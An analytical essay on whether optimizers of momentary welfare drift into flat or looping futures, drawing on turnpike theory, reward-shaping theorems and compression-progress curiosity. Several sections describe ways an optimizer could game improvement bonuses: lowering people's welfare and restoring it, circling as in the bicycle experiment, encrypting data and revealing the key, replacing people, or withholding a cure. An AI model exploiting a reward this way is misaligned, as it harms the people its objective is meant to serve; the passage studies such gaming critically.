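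In education, a tool can improve immediate results but worsen later ones. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school pupils in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with a standard chat interface to GPT-4, some with a tutoring version that gave hints designed by teachers, and some without AI. The standard version raised practice scores by 48 percent and the tutoring version by 127 percent. On a later exam without AI, pupils who had used the standard version scored 17 percent lower than those who had practised without AI. Pupils who had used the tutoring version scored about the same as those who had practised without AI.

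A system that maximized practice scores would therefore have harmed some of the pupils it seemed to help. But trajectory value isn't needed to explain the harm, because a momentary objective that covered a long enough period would count the poor exam, and everything the pupils later failed to understand, as losses. A test of whether improvement matters in itself would have to compare pupils who had equally good and bad days in opposite orders. None of these experiments does that, and none of the systems in them is designed to maximize anyone's welfare.

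Ratings from ordinary use show a similar conflict. In *Who's in Charge?*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, looking for ones that might distort a user's beliefs, replace her own value judgments, or lead her to act against her values. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases, but these were more common when the topic was relationships or other personal matters. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for this kind of harm. Ratings fell below the usual level when there were signs that a user had actually adopted the assistant's value judgments, or had followed its advice and acted against her own values. However, users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations favorably, so waiting for their later ratings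 would not have corrected the score.

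## Does maximizing momentary value produce a flat or repeating future?

Scoring whole histories instead of single moments is worth the extra trouble only if maximizing momentary value would lead to stagnation. Nobody has built an optimizer powerful enough to test this, so the best evidence comes from mathematics. Some proofs show that, under certain conditions, the highest-scoring future repeats or stays almost still, but there are also examples in which it does neither.

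### Repetition in a finite world

Suppose the world has finitely many states, nothing happens by chance, and the optimizer follows a fixed policy, always taking the same action in the same state. It must eventually return to an earlier state, because it runs out of new ones. It then takes the same action as before, which leads to the same next state, so it repeats the loop forever. Asadi, Chatterjee and de Raaij (2025), in *Lower Bound on Howard Policy Iteration for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, call this a lasso-shaped run, because a path that never crosses itself leads into a loop.

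This argument applies to any objective. An optimizer that maximized only progress would also end up in a loop if it followed a fixed policy in a finite world, and over each loop its gains in value would equal its losses. Adding a record of the past creates more states, which delays the repetition, but only a record that could grow forever would prevent it. So a momentary objective doesn't cause the repetition itself, but only affects which loop the optimizer chooses.

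For an endless future, mathematicians usually compare long-run averages instead of sums. *Regret Analysis in Deterministic Reinforcement Learning* (Tranos and Proutiere, 2021) proves that some simple cycle, a loop that visits no state twice before it closes, achieves the best average. The path into the loop doesn't affect this average. The proof assumes that the optimizer can get from any state to any other, so the starting state doesn't matter.

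The proof works by cutting loops into smaller ones. Imagine a loop with scores of 4, 10, 4, 6 and 8, in which both 4s are the same state. Its average is 6.4. The optimizer could instead repeat only the first part, 4 and 10, which averages 7, or only the second part, 4, 6 and 8, which averages 6. The average of the whole lies between the averages of its parts, so at least one part is at least as good as the whole. If that part still visits a state twice, it can be split in the same way, until only a simple cycle is left. Asadi and colleagues add that a policy with a memory can't achieve a higher long-run average than the best fixed policy.

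Here is a small example with three options:

| Option | Scores | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | 6, 6, 6, 6, … | 6 |
| Alternate | 10, 4, 10, 4, … | 7 |
| Climb and start again | 3, 5, 7, 9, 3, 5, 7, 9, … | 6 |

The optimizer alternates. The third option has three rises for every fall, but its average is no better than that of holding 6 forever. If each option starts with the first score listed, alternating also scores highest at every discount factor. If the optimizer could hold 10, it would stay there, because no loop can average more than its best state.

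The proof puts no useful limit on the length of the loop. A world described by 300 yes-or-no facts has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, and a simple cycle might pass through most of them, so nobody living in it would ever notice that it repeats. But maximizing average value does favor short loops to some extent. A simple cycle of a thousand steps visits a thousand different states, so its average value can't be higher than that of the thousand best states. If some of those are worse than others, a shorter loop through the best few would score higher, as long as the optimizer can move between them directly.

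Finding the best loop is fairly easy if someone can list all the states. Karp's 1978 algorithm takes time roughly proportional to the number of states times the number of possible moves. Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, prove that changing one action at a time, always the one with the largest predicted gain, is also efficient. A popular alternative, which changes the actions in all states at once, can take exponentially many rounds. But no computer could list all the states of the real world, so an actual optimizer would probably settle for a good loop rather than the best one.

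### The turnpike property

In many planning problems, the best path moves to a steady state, stays near it for most of the time, and leaves only near the end. Dorfman, Samuelson and Solow named this the turnpike property in 1958, after an American word for a highway. On a long journey, it is quicker to drive to the highway first, even if that adds some distance at each end, though the minor roads may be quicker on a short one.

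Faulwasser and Grüne (2020), in *Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control*, trace the pattern back to work on economics by Ramsey in 1928 and von Neumann in 1938. Control engineers also found it in the 1970s, under a different name.

*Turnpike in optimal control and beyond* (Trélat and Zuazua, 2025) quotes the passage that introduced the name "turnpike", which describes an economy growing at the highest steady rate it can sustain. The constant on a turnpike may therefore be a rate of growth rather than a level. The paper also gives the example of a runner in a 1,500-metre race, whose best plan is to keep an almost constant speed between the start and the finish while her position keeps changing. If welfare could grow without limit, the turnpike for an optimizer of momentary welfare might be endless growth.

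*Dissipativity and optimal control* (Grüne, 2021) gives a simple numerical example in which growth does stop. A company invests x and gets back 5x^0.34 after one period. A planner divides the return between reinvestment and consumption, trying to maximize the sum of the logarithms of each period's consumption. The logarithm makes an extra unit of consumption count for less when consumption is already high.

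Grüne calculates the best paths for horizons of 5, 7 and so on up to 19 periods. On these paths, investment is near 2.2344 most of the time and falls to almost nothing at the end, since anything still invested when time runs out is wasted. Lengthening the horizon only adds periods in which investment is near 2.2344.

In the same equations, if the planner starts with an investment of 0.5 and the end is far off, consumption over the first five periods is about 2.61, 3.65, 4.09, 4.25 and 4.31. It then levels off near 4.34. In the last three periods it rises again, to about 4.5, 4.8 and 5.9. This rise isn't a sign of progress, since it comes from using up the capital.

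This final spree happens only if the planner knows when the world will end. If the world instead has a one in ten chance of ending after each period, which is equivalent to a discount factor of 0.9, the planner settles at a lower investment of about 1.90 and stays there until the world ends.

### When the turnpike appears

The main condition for a turnpike has the technical name of strict dissipativity. A household with a steady income and some savings gives a rough idea of it. The household can live above its income for a while, but only by spending its savings, and those are limited. A planning problem is dissipative if a path can beat the best steady state only by using up some limited stock in this way. The strict version adds a toll for every step away from the steady state, which increases with the distance:

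score this step − score at the steady state ≤ stock used up this step − toll

Adding up the tolls over all the steps shows why the best path can't stay far from the steady state for long. Suppose the whole stock is worth 20, and that going to the steady state and staying there scores at most 10 less than being there from the start. The best path has to score at least as well, so its tolls can add up to at most 10 + 20 = 30. If each step far from the steady state incurs a toll of at least 1, the best path has at most 30 such steps, however long the future lasts.

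The same reasoning explains why the best path usually leaves only near the end. A path that leaves and returns uses up some stock and then has to rebuild it, so it has no net gain to offset the losses from being away. A path that never returns can keep what it gained by using up the stock.

Grüne's argument also requires that the optimizer can reach the steady state while giving up only a limited amount of value. He reports that in discrete-time problems where the optimizer can steer well enough, strict dissipativity holds exactly when all nearly optimal paths show the turnpike pattern. So assuming strict dissipativity in these problems is not much stronger than assuming the turnpike pattern itself.

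Trélat and Zuazua warn that the assumption is very strong when it has to hold everywhere, and "difficult (not to say impossible) to check" in practical cases. They also describe problems in which it fails. In one, a point moves around a plane, and there is a single best place to hold it still. Holding it there takes constant effort, while circling at a certain distance from the center adds nothing to the total being minimized. Over 100 units of time, that total is about 52.4 for the best path near the resting place and about 45.7 for the best path overall, which spends most of its time circling. So the optimizer circles, much as it alternated between 10 and 4 in the earlier example.

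In another of their examples, the best paths are chaotic, so they neither settle down nor repeat. All of these objectives are momentary, so a momentary objective can produce a flat future, a repeating one or an endlessly irregular one, depending on the world.

### Why the optimizer gives up a gradual climb

An optimizer that gives improvement no weight can still produce it in the early part of the future, though critics of momentary objectives sometimes talk as if it would produce none. In the investment example, consumption rises by about two thirds before it levels off, and the people who live through the rise become better off. If the present is far below the best that anyone could reach, an optimizer of momentary welfare has strong reason to end poverty and disease soon.

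Maximizing momentary welfare gives no reason to improve gradually when faster improvement is possible. Suppose welfare could either rise from 1 to 10, one unit per step, or start at 10 and stay there. Over the first ten steps, welfare totals 55 in the gradual case and 100 in the immediate one. The two futures are the same afterwards, so the gradual rise loses 45 units, and nothing in a momentary objective offsets that loss.

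A steady climb from 1 to 10 averages 5.5 however long it takes, so it forgoes 4.5 units for every step it lasts. In a future of a thousand steps, where the highest possible total is 10,000, the costs are:

| Length of the climb | Welfare forgone | Share of the highest possible total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 45 | 0.45% |
| 100 steps | 450 | 4.5% |
| 1,000 steps | 4,500 | 45% |

If welfare rises gradually to its ceiling over a small part of a long future, little total welfare is lost, so an objective that gave even a modest weight to gradual improvement could preserve the rise. Stretching the rise over the whole future would lose nearly half of the total welfare possible. Someone who wants improvement never to end, in a world where welfare has a ceiling, has to think it worth a loss of roughly that size, unless improvement can keep slowing as it nears the ceiling.

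A climb can also be gradual because a faster one would require too large a cut in consumption. In Grüne's model, the planner could go from an investment of 0.5 to the steady state in a single period, but consumption in that period would be about 1.7 instead of 2.6. The sum of the logarithms of consumption would be lower, so the best plan spreads the climb over several periods. Maximizing momentary welfare therefore leads to some gradual change, but only because faster change would make people worse off at the time.

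### What happens to attributes that an objective omits

A well-known theorem might seem to show that omitting improvement from an objective would be disastrous. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. More of any attribute is always better for the person. But the attributes depend on the same limited resources, so once those are fully used, more of one attribute requires less of another.

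The paper first proves that if the robot's path settles, it settles where every omitted attribute is at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that it does count. This need not be terrible, since the minimum might be tolerable.

The main theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or very bad, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. The person's welfare then falls below any given level, however the robot optimizes. The paper's example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but its objective includes only the first two. The overall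 value rises for a while, levels off and then falls quickly.

A reviewer for NeurIPS (2020), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, thought the submitted version did too little to explain how much its results depended on its assumptions. One assumption was that more of every attribute is always better. Another, which the reviewer considered extremely strong, was that each attribute adds to the total value independently of the others. The published version uses the second assumption only in a convenient test for whether the main theorem applies.

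The theorem is about attributes of states, but improvement is a feature of a history, so applying the theorem would require treating each possible history as a single state, with total welfare and amount of improvement as two of its attributes. The assumptions then fit badly. The proof requires the attributes to compete, but an optimizer that raises welfare from 1 to 10 increases both. They compete only when the choice is between a quick rise and a slow one. And in a future that is flat after the early rise, improvement per step is zero, which is not arbitrarily low. The theorem gives a good reason to worry that an optimizer could destroy attributes such as health or freedom for the sake of others, but it doesn't show that omitting improvement would lead to unlimited losses.

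*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) found that across a wide range of environments, optimizing an imperfect objective often helps up to some critical point and does harm beyond it. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) gives a condition under which some disastrous objectives depend on every attribute, so an objective that includes improvement could still be disastrous. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that even the true objective scores only outcomes, not how they came about. Its model can therefore represent the value of improvement only if each outcome is a whole history.

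Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also discuss remedies. If the robot could keep every attribute omitted from its objective unchanged, anything that raised its score would be good for the person. If the robot doesn't waste resources, the person can have it work on whichever attributes matter most at the moment and keep updating the list. This works as long as the robot neither changes the world faster than people can react nor stops them from changing its objective. People who found that they missed progress could then ask for it, though by then the easy opportunities for gradual improvement might be gone.

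### What could block the prediction

Many states might be equally good. If a thousand ways of life all score 10 and moving between them loses no welfare, a momentary objective ranks keeping one forever and living each in turn equally. But any small difference breaks the tie. A strong optimizer will stop moving if one way of life scores 10.001, or if each move lowers welfare by 0.001. It will keep moving if a change of scene adds 0.001 more welfare than the move takes away. It is therefore safer to predict that welfare will level off than that everything will stay the same, because the second prediction can depend on differences this small.

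Chance prevents exact repetition but doesn't restore progress. Suppose a state worth 10 has a one in ten chance at each step of collapsing to 4, and the world always recovers to 10 one step later. The sequence never settles into a fixed loop, but its long-run average value is about 9.45, with no upward trend, and a century in the distant future would look much like the one before it. Someone who objects to a repeating future would probably object almost as much to one that repeats only on average.

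A growing number of states is a more serious obstacle. The argument about loops requires a finite world, and many turnpike results require limits on how far the state can move. In Grüne's example, a planner must keep a number between −2 and 2 with as little effort as possible, and the number doubles at every step if left alone. The best path stays near 0 most of the time. Without the limits, the planner can avoid all effort by letting the number grow forever, and the turnpike disappears.

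A civilization that kept finding new energy, new knowledge or new kinds of pleasure might also keep growing. But growth doesn't imply more welfare for each person. If welfare has a ceiling, growth might only mean that more people live at the ceiling. Total welfare would then rise each century without anyone's life being better than earlier lives.

The state may also include enough about people's minds to make variety valuable in the moment. Suppose an activity is worth 10 to someone who hasn't done it in the last two steps, and 6 to someone who has. A person with only one activity gets 10 at first and then 6 forever. If she rotates through three activities, she gets 10 every time, so an optimizer of momentary welfare will give her all three. It has no reason to invent a fourth unless her enjoyment depends on activities being new to her, and not merely on having had a rest from them. Even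 then, making her forget old activities might be easier than inventing new ones, as the earlier model of people who adapt suggests.

### Would a capable optimizer get bored?

Some people think a capable optimizer would avoid repetition anyway. An agent that always does the same thing may miss something better, which is presumably one reason animals get bored. Any intelligent machine also has to explore, so it might develop something like boredom without anyone putting it in the objective.

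Yudkowsky rejects this argument in *In Praise of Boredom*. As in *Value is Fragile*, he thinks an efficient machine could explore without craving novelty as humans do. He imagines one whose only goal is to make paperclips. It starts by putting a lot of resources into finding better methods. As the gains from searching shrink, it searches less and makes more paperclips, always by the best method it has found.

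A simple calculation supports him. Suppose the optimizer is at level 9 and gets no value during a step spent searching, but success would raise every later step to 10. Searching is then worthwhile if its chance of success is above about 9 in a million with a million steps left, or about 9 percent with a hundred left. A long future therefore justifies a lot of searching, but every failure is some evidence that there is nothing better to find. If the optimizer has already proved that 10 is the maximum and can hold it, it has no reason to search.

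Tranos and Proutiere's main result supports a similar point about learning. They study a learner that knows where each action leads but has to discover the average rewards from noisy results. To do well in every world of this kind, it must keep trying actions that seem inferior, but the minimum number of such trials grows only with the logarithm of time. If it needs 10 trials for every unit of the natural logarithm, that is about 69 trials in the first thousand steps (7 percent) and 138 in the first million (about 0.014 percent). So exploration may never stop, but it can become so rare that it hardly changes what the future is like.

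Exploration remains useful in a changing world, as it did for Dubey's simulated learners when their food moved. An optimizer with rivals, or with machinery that broke down in new ways, might have to keep experimenting for a very long time. But the experiments need not be part of anyone's life. Yudkowsky imagines an alien civilization where everyone plays the most exciting level of the most exciting video game ever found, while machines without feelings search for a better one. The aliens' lives improve when the machines find one and otherwise stay the same.

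He also specifies the kind of novelty people want. We don't get bored of breathing or thinking, but we do get bored of playing the same level of a game, and slightly changing the colors of the pixels doesn't make it new. He suggests that an activity is new, in the sense that matters, when there is still something to learn from it. An optimizer's experiments might not offer this kind of novelty. Testing the ten-thousandth alloy for a paperclip is exploration, but few people would find it interesting. The claim that capable agents must explore therefore holds only while they have something useful to learn, and it gives little assurance of a varied future for anyone else.

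### What would settle the question

If momentary welfare has a ceiling, and an optimizer could reliably keep people there using few resources, welfare in the highest-scoring future would almost certainly level off. If people can't stay at their best without rest or contrast, the optimizer would have to alternate between higher and lower welfare. If there is no ceiling, it might keep raising welfare forever. Nobody knows which of these is true, and the answer may differ between humans and minds the optimizer designs.

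Simulations could help with the rest. To check for the turnpike property, Grüne suggests computing the best paths from many starting points and for many horizons to see whether they settle near the same state. Researchers could do this for simulated societies whose members remember, learn and get bored, then make the societies richer and see whether the best loops get longer or stay short.

This would give only an indication. Proof would require finding the stock in the dissipativity condition, and the work needed to find it usually grows very quickly with the number of variables. The designers would also have to decide how much a person's welfare at a given moment depends on her memories and on having something new to learn. That decision could largely determine the result, because a society whose members are happy rotating among three activities will get only those three.

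## Can a reward for improvement be maximized without real improvement?

Designers who worry that an optimizer will settle into a few good states could add an improvement bonus to its objective. A strong optimizer will earn the bonus in the easiest way available, so whether it produces real improvement depends on exactly what the bonus rewards.

Suppose welfare starts at 0 and can take any level from 0 to 10, and the optimizer can move everyone to any level in one step. The objective is total welfare plus k times some measure of improvement. The table shows how three histories score over ten steps, before multiplying by k.

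| Measure | Jump to 10 and stay | Climb by 1 each step | Alternate between 10 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 100 | 55 | 50 |
| Gains minus losses | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Gains only | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| New highs only | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Square root of each gain | 3.2 | 10 | 15.8 |
| Square root of each rise to a new high | 3.2 | 10 | 3.2 |

### Gains minus losses

When losses count as much as gains, the intermediate levels cancel out, as they did in the simple version of Glasgow's view, and the bonus is k times the net change from the starting level to the final level. A fall of 10 followed by a rise of 10 therefore earns no bonus. The optimizer has an extra reason to finish at a high level, but no reason to reach it slowly.

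With discounting, the terms cancel only if the bonus discounts the new level too. For a move from level w₀ to level w₁, the bonus is then k(γw₁ − w₀), and over an endless future the bonuses add up to

k(γw₁ − w₀) + γk(γw₂ − w₁) + γ²k(γw₃ − w₂) + … = −kw₀

When the discounted rewards are added up, each later level appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. Only the starting level remains, and it is the same for every future the optimizer could choose. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, jumping from 0 to 10 gives a reward of 9k, but every later step at 10 gives −k, which adds up to −9k after discounting.

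Suppose the designers forget to discount the new level and use plain differences. The total bonus is then

−kw₀ + k(1 − γ)(w₁ + γw₂ + γ²w₃ + …)

This is a constant plus a multiple of discounted welfare, so an optimizer already maximizing discounted welfare would rank all futures as before.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved a general theorem about bonuses of this kind. Each state s has a number Φ(s), called its potential, and the bonus for moving from s to s′ is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Whatever the potentials are, adding the bonus doesn't change which policies are best. Without discounting (γ = 1), the theorem requires that the process eventually reach a final state with a potential of 0, so that the bonus for the last move cancels the bonuses from earlier moves.

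The proof uses the same cancellation. From a given starting state, the bonus changes the value of every policy by the same amount, −Φ(s), so it doesn't affect how policies compare. Nearly optimal policies therefore stay nearly optimal, as Klassen (2016) points out in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the theorem.

Ng and colleagues also proved that if a bonus for moving between states doesn't have this form, adding it changes which policies are best in at least one environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the result to all changes to a reward that preserve the best policies.

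Engineers like the theorem because it lets them guide a learner without changing its goal. If they make the potential rise as a robot nears its destination, the robot gets feedback long before it arrives. But the theorem is a problem for someone who thinks improvement is valuable in itself. An optimizer can't exploit such a bonus, but only because the bonus doesn't change what the optimizer should do.

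The guarantee also assumes that the potentials stay fixed. Suppose instead that people rate city life 10 and country life 0 this year, and the ratings swap every year. If each move is scored by that year's ratings, an optimizer can earn 10 every year by moving everyone back and forth, though nobody is ever better off than the year before. Comparing this year's rating with the one recorded last year would prevent this. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews rewards that change during training and examines which further conditions they need.

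### Gains only

If an objective rewards gains in welfare but doesn't separately penalize losses, an optimizer can earn the reward repeatedly by letting welfare fall and then raising it again. A designer might leave out the penalty because the objective already counts the low welfare that follows a loss. But two steps at 10 are worth 20, while alternating between 10 and 0 is worth 10 + 10k every two steps, where k is the weight on gains, so the optimizer does better by alternating whenever k exceeds 1.

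A smaller fall would work too. Falling by d and recovering loses d units of welfare and gains a bonus of kd. If k is above 1, every fall raises the total reward, and the deepest raises it most. If k is below 1, no one-step fall raises it, so a small bonus, such as the one half in the earlier example of a short life, may look safe.

But the threshold depends on how quickly the optimizer can act. Suppose a step is one day, and the optimizer can make people miserable and restore them within an hour. The misery then reduces total welfare by a twenty-fourth as much as a full day of it would, but the recovery earns the same bonus, so any k above 1/24 is enough. A sufficiently fast optimizer can exploit any bonus, however small, unless the objective measures welfare too rarely to detect the episode.

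Something similar happened when Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and didn't punish it for driving away. In the passage that Klassen quotes, they report that it drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point. It earned a reward on the part of each circle that took it closer to the goal and wasn't penalized on the rest.

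In Klassen's simple version, every ordinary move loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. If each move in the right direction also earns 3, a step forward is worth 2 and a step back is worth −1. Going forward and back therefore earns 1, and the bicycle can repeat it forever. If each step back also loses 3, the round trip is worth −2, as it was without the bonus, so the bicycle gains nothing by delaying.

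Designers could go further and make losses count for more than gains. A fall followed by an equal recovery would then reduce the total reward, so the optimizer would have no incentive to cause the fall. But this makes a flat future more likely. The optimizer in the earlier example alternated between 10 and 4 because the highest level it could hold was 6. An extra penalty of more than a third of a unit for each unit lost would make it hold 6 instead.

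### New highs only

Another way to stop the optimizer from exploiting repeated falls is to reward welfare only when it exceeds its previous best. If welfare starts at 0 and can't rise above 10, the bonuses can never total more than 10k, however long history lasts.

The optimizer can earn the entire bonus for improvement in one step, so it jumps to 10 and stays there, as it would without the bonus.

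A brief peak also earns the same bonus as a lasting improvement. Suppose everyone is at 8, and the optimizer can either keep them there for a hundred steps or raise them to 10 for one step and then leave them at 7 for the other 99. The peak produces 97 fewer units of total welfare, so the optimizer would choose it only if k were above 48.5, which makes this problem minor when the bonus is modest.

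The limit of 10 also disappears if each person has her own record, as she might on Katkov's view that progress matters only within individual lives. Suppose everyone spends her first step at 0 and the rest of her life at 10, and let k be 2. If people live for ten steps, welfare and bonuses together add an average of 11 per step to the objective for each person alive. If they live for two steps, the average is 15. Someone who lives at 10 forever adds only 10 per step once she has earned her bonus. An optimizer could therefore do best by replacing people as quickly as possible, unless the objective also counted their deaths as a loss.

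### Paying for slow climbs

Unlike these bonuses, a bonus equal to the square root of each rise gives the optimizer a reason to prefer a gradual rise to a sudden one. Ten rises of 1 earn a total of 10, while a single rise of 10 earns about 3.2.

The square root has to apply only to new highs. If it also rewarded recovering lost welfare, the optimizer could gain by causing even tiny falls. With k equal to 1, it would lose 0.01 from a welfare drop of 0.01 and gain 0.1 from the recovery. Subtracting the square root of each fall wouldn't solve this, because the optimizer could lower people's welfare in one step and raise it again in several.

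When this bonus applies only to new highs, it produces something close to what critics of a flat future want. If k is 10 and history lasts a thousand steps, the best plan starts with a rise of about 2.9, reaches 8 after ten steps and 9.8 after a hundred, and keeps rising by ever smaller amounts until the end. It gives up only about 120 of a possible 10,000 units of welfare.

Much of this endless improvement would mean little to anyone, though. By the last few steps the rises are about 0.00003 each, far too small for a person to notice. The designers could count only rises of at least a minimum size, but then there could be only a limited number of them before welfare reached 10 and improvement stopped.

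The bonus also rewards the optimizer for starting people low. Suppose it founds a new colony with its own record and can choose the colonists' starting level. The best choice is about 9.6 when k is 1, but 0 when k is 10. With k at 10, the optimizer would create people in the worst possible condition so that it could improve their lives, and would then hold them below the level they could have had. Masny's objection to making early generations worse off to create an upward pattern applies here.

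### A reward for getting better at understanding

The bonuses so far reward rising welfare. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber instead proposes rewarding an agent for getting better at summarizing its experience. He argues that the same drive explains much of human curiosity, science, art and humor.

A compressor is a program that stores data in fewer bits by using its regularities, as a zip program does with a repetitive document. Understanding the data better usually makes a shorter summary possible. For example, Newton's law of gravity can replace a long list of measurements of falling apples with a short formula and small corrections. Schmidhuber's agent stores everything it observes and keeps trying to improve its compressor. Whenever it finds a better one, it earns a reward proportional to the number of bits saved.

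Rewarding an agent for finding shorter summaries of what it observes gives it no reason to sit in a dark room, because it soon learns to summarize the darkness and can't shorten the summary any further. The reward also gives it no lasting reason to watch random static, which it can never learn to summarize. In 1990 Schmidhuber had rewarded agents for prediction errors, which static produces forever. The following year he began rewarding improvements in prediction instead. He compares the result to choosing a song. You want something unfamiliar that you can still learn to follow, because a song you have just heard ten times is too predictable and one with a completely strange rhythm may seem like noise.

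The agent can't profit by forgetting what it knows and learning it again. Schmidhuber requires it to test the old and new compressors on the same history, and in the simplest version of the reward, a worse compressor loses as many bits as a better one saves. The loophole comes from the arrival of new data. Leaving aside the size of the first compressor, adding up all the rewards gives

total reward = bits needed to store each new observation when it arrives, added up − bits needed to store the whole history at the end

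The agent therefore scores highest if its observations look complicated when they arrive and then turn out to be simple. Many scientific discoveries fit this pattern, but an agent can also produce it artificially.

Yudkowsky made this objection at the 2009 Singularity Summit after Schmidhuber, by Yudkowsky's account, proposed gains in compression as the right goal for an AI. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI with this goal would build a device that encrypts very regular streams of 1s and 0s and then reveals the key. Suppose the device encrypts a million zeros with a secret 256-bit key. The result looks random, so the AI needs about a million bits to store it. Once the AI sees the key, it can store the same data as a million zeros encrypted with that key, which takes a few hundred bits and a short program. It has saved nearly a million bits without learning anything of interest, and the device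 can immediately repeat the process with a new key.

An agent that encrypts the zeros and then reveals the key resembles the optimizer that lowers welfare in order to raise it. Encryption makes the history harder to summarize, which carries no penalty, and revealing the key makes it easier, which earns a reward. The obvious correction is to penalize the agent for the bits that new observations add, but its total reward then depends only on the length of the final summary, which it can keep short by staying in the dark, where there is little new to observe.

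Schmidhuber allows designers to combine the curiosity reward with rewards for other goals, and he explicitly sets aside the possibility that curiosity does harm. He argues for building it in because it helps agents with limited computing power when other rewards are rare. This is a reasonable defense of curiosity as a means of learning, but it doesn't justify making compression progress the whole objective of an optimizer that can create its own puzzles.

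### Can better measurement remove the loophole?

Looks (2010), in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, discusses a similar counterexample by Steve Rayhawk. A pseudorandom generator turns a short seed into a long sequence that looks random. A seed of 30 bits could produce about a billion bits, and an agent that learned the seed could discard nearly all of them.

Looks shows that the size of the reward depends on how the agent scores a summary. If only the length of the program counts, learning the seed saves nothing, because the agent could already have stored a short program that tries every possible seed until one matches the start of the sequence. If run time also counts a little, with each halving worth one bit, learning a seed of n bits saves about log n bits. For a seed of 30 bits, that is about 5 bits instead of a billion.

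So the counterexample fails against an agent with unlimited time to search. But Looks points out that compression progress was meant for agents that lack the resources to try every seed, and for them the problem remains. He suggests weighting data differently, so that the agent is rewarded for progress on books or human faces but not on pseudorandom sequences.

Weights would rule out a stream of zeros, but perhaps not an encrypted library. If the device encrypts books the agent has already read and then reveals the key, the agent makes a great deal of progress on data about books. Designers would have to exclude this case too, and the weights would gradually become a description of what people find worth learning. That might be the right approach, but it would mean giving up on a single simple formula.

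Looks also argues that people care about how quickly they can consume a reward. Many experiments suggest that people discount hyperbolically, valuing a reward r after a delay of t at about r/(1 + t). Someone choosing between 10 now and 15 in three days values them at 10 and 3.75, so she takes the 10. If both rewards are delayed by another ten days, she values them at 0.91 and 1.07 and prefers to wait. With a constant discount factor of 0.9 per day, she would prefer to wait in both cases.

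People who discount like this may rush through something they would have enjoyed more at a slower pace. Looks suggests that they therefore like experiences that limit their pace. This gives an optimizer a reason to provide some gradual progress even without a bonus for it. If a novel is more enjoyable when readers can't skip to the end, the extra enjoyment already counts towards their welfare.

A self-improving system has to choose what to work on before it knows what it will learn. In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) therefore define the interestingness of something as the compression progress a system can expect from further effort on it.

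They prove that, under two standard assumptions about which data are likely, the chance of another breakthrough falls exponentially with the time since the last one. Each extra unit of stagnation, in their mathematical measure of effort, roughly halves that chance. They also ran about 120 million, 34 million and 2.3 billion small programs on three very different kinds of simple computer, and found the same general pattern. The practical advice is to keep working on whatever has produced progress recently.

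None of this answers Yudkowsky's objection. Herrmann and Schmidhuber explain how to avoid random noise, but they don't consider data that an agent encrypts in order to decrypt later. Their account may favor such data. They think an object is most interesting when it makes new, shorter descriptions of past experience possible, and revealing the key to encrypted data does this. A device that had just revealed a key would also have made very recent progress.

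Herrmann and Schmidhuber mention asking a language model what people would find worth learning. This would probably help, since a model trained on human writing would be unlikely to recommend a billion encrypted zeros. They doubt that it is enough for a system that must make progress in areas people haven't explored. But for an objective that is supposed to serve people, relying on human ideas of what is interesting seems more like an advantage.

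Even without such tricks, steady improvement could exhaust the available resources surprisingly soon. Yudkowsky considers people who demand that their lives get 2 percent better every year, and supposes that the value of a life can grow only as the cube of brain size. The brain must then grow tenfold about every 350 years. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so he estimates that such a life could last about 28,000 years. This allows for 80 tenfold increases, as if the brain started as a single atom. A human brain already has about 10²⁶ atoms, which would leave about 19,000 years. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed cube rule and on the demand for percentage growth. People satisfied with a fixed improvement each year could continue far longer.

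### What a sound objective would need

An objective that rewards improvement must not let the optimizer gain by lowering welfare and then restoring it. The bonus for the recovery must be worth less than the welfare lost in the meantime, whether the fall lasts an hour or a century, and whether the optimizer causes it by harming people or by replacing them.

The bonus must also be able to change the optimizer's choices, which rules out a pure difference of potentials. It needs records that the optimizer can't rewrite, and changing how improvement is measured must not by itself count as progress.

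It is harder to stop the optimizer from creating problems so that it can solve them. The objective could give credit for ending a disease only if the disease existed before the optimizer took control. But a rule against all new problems would exclude too much, because people who climb mountains or write symphonies create difficulties for themselves on purpose. The objective would have to distinguish a challenge that someone has reason to want from an obstacle that exists only to raise the score, and none of the formulas above can do that.

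Any formula that rewards gradual improvement faces a further difficulty. If the same people could either jump to a welfare level of 10 or climb there slowly, the jump would leave them at least as well off at every step. An objective that ranks the climb higher therefore rewards the optimizer for withholding welfare it could have provided. The only way to avoid this is to always favor the jump.

Velleman could reply that gradual improvement may include something an immediate jump can't, such as people's success in working things out for themselves. The objective could then reward that success directly instead of the rate of improvement. But the designers would still have to decide what the optimizer should do when it already has the answer. Few people mind if a teacher withholds the solution to an exercise, but an optimizer would earn the same kind of reward by withholding a cure for cancer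 so that doctors could discover it.

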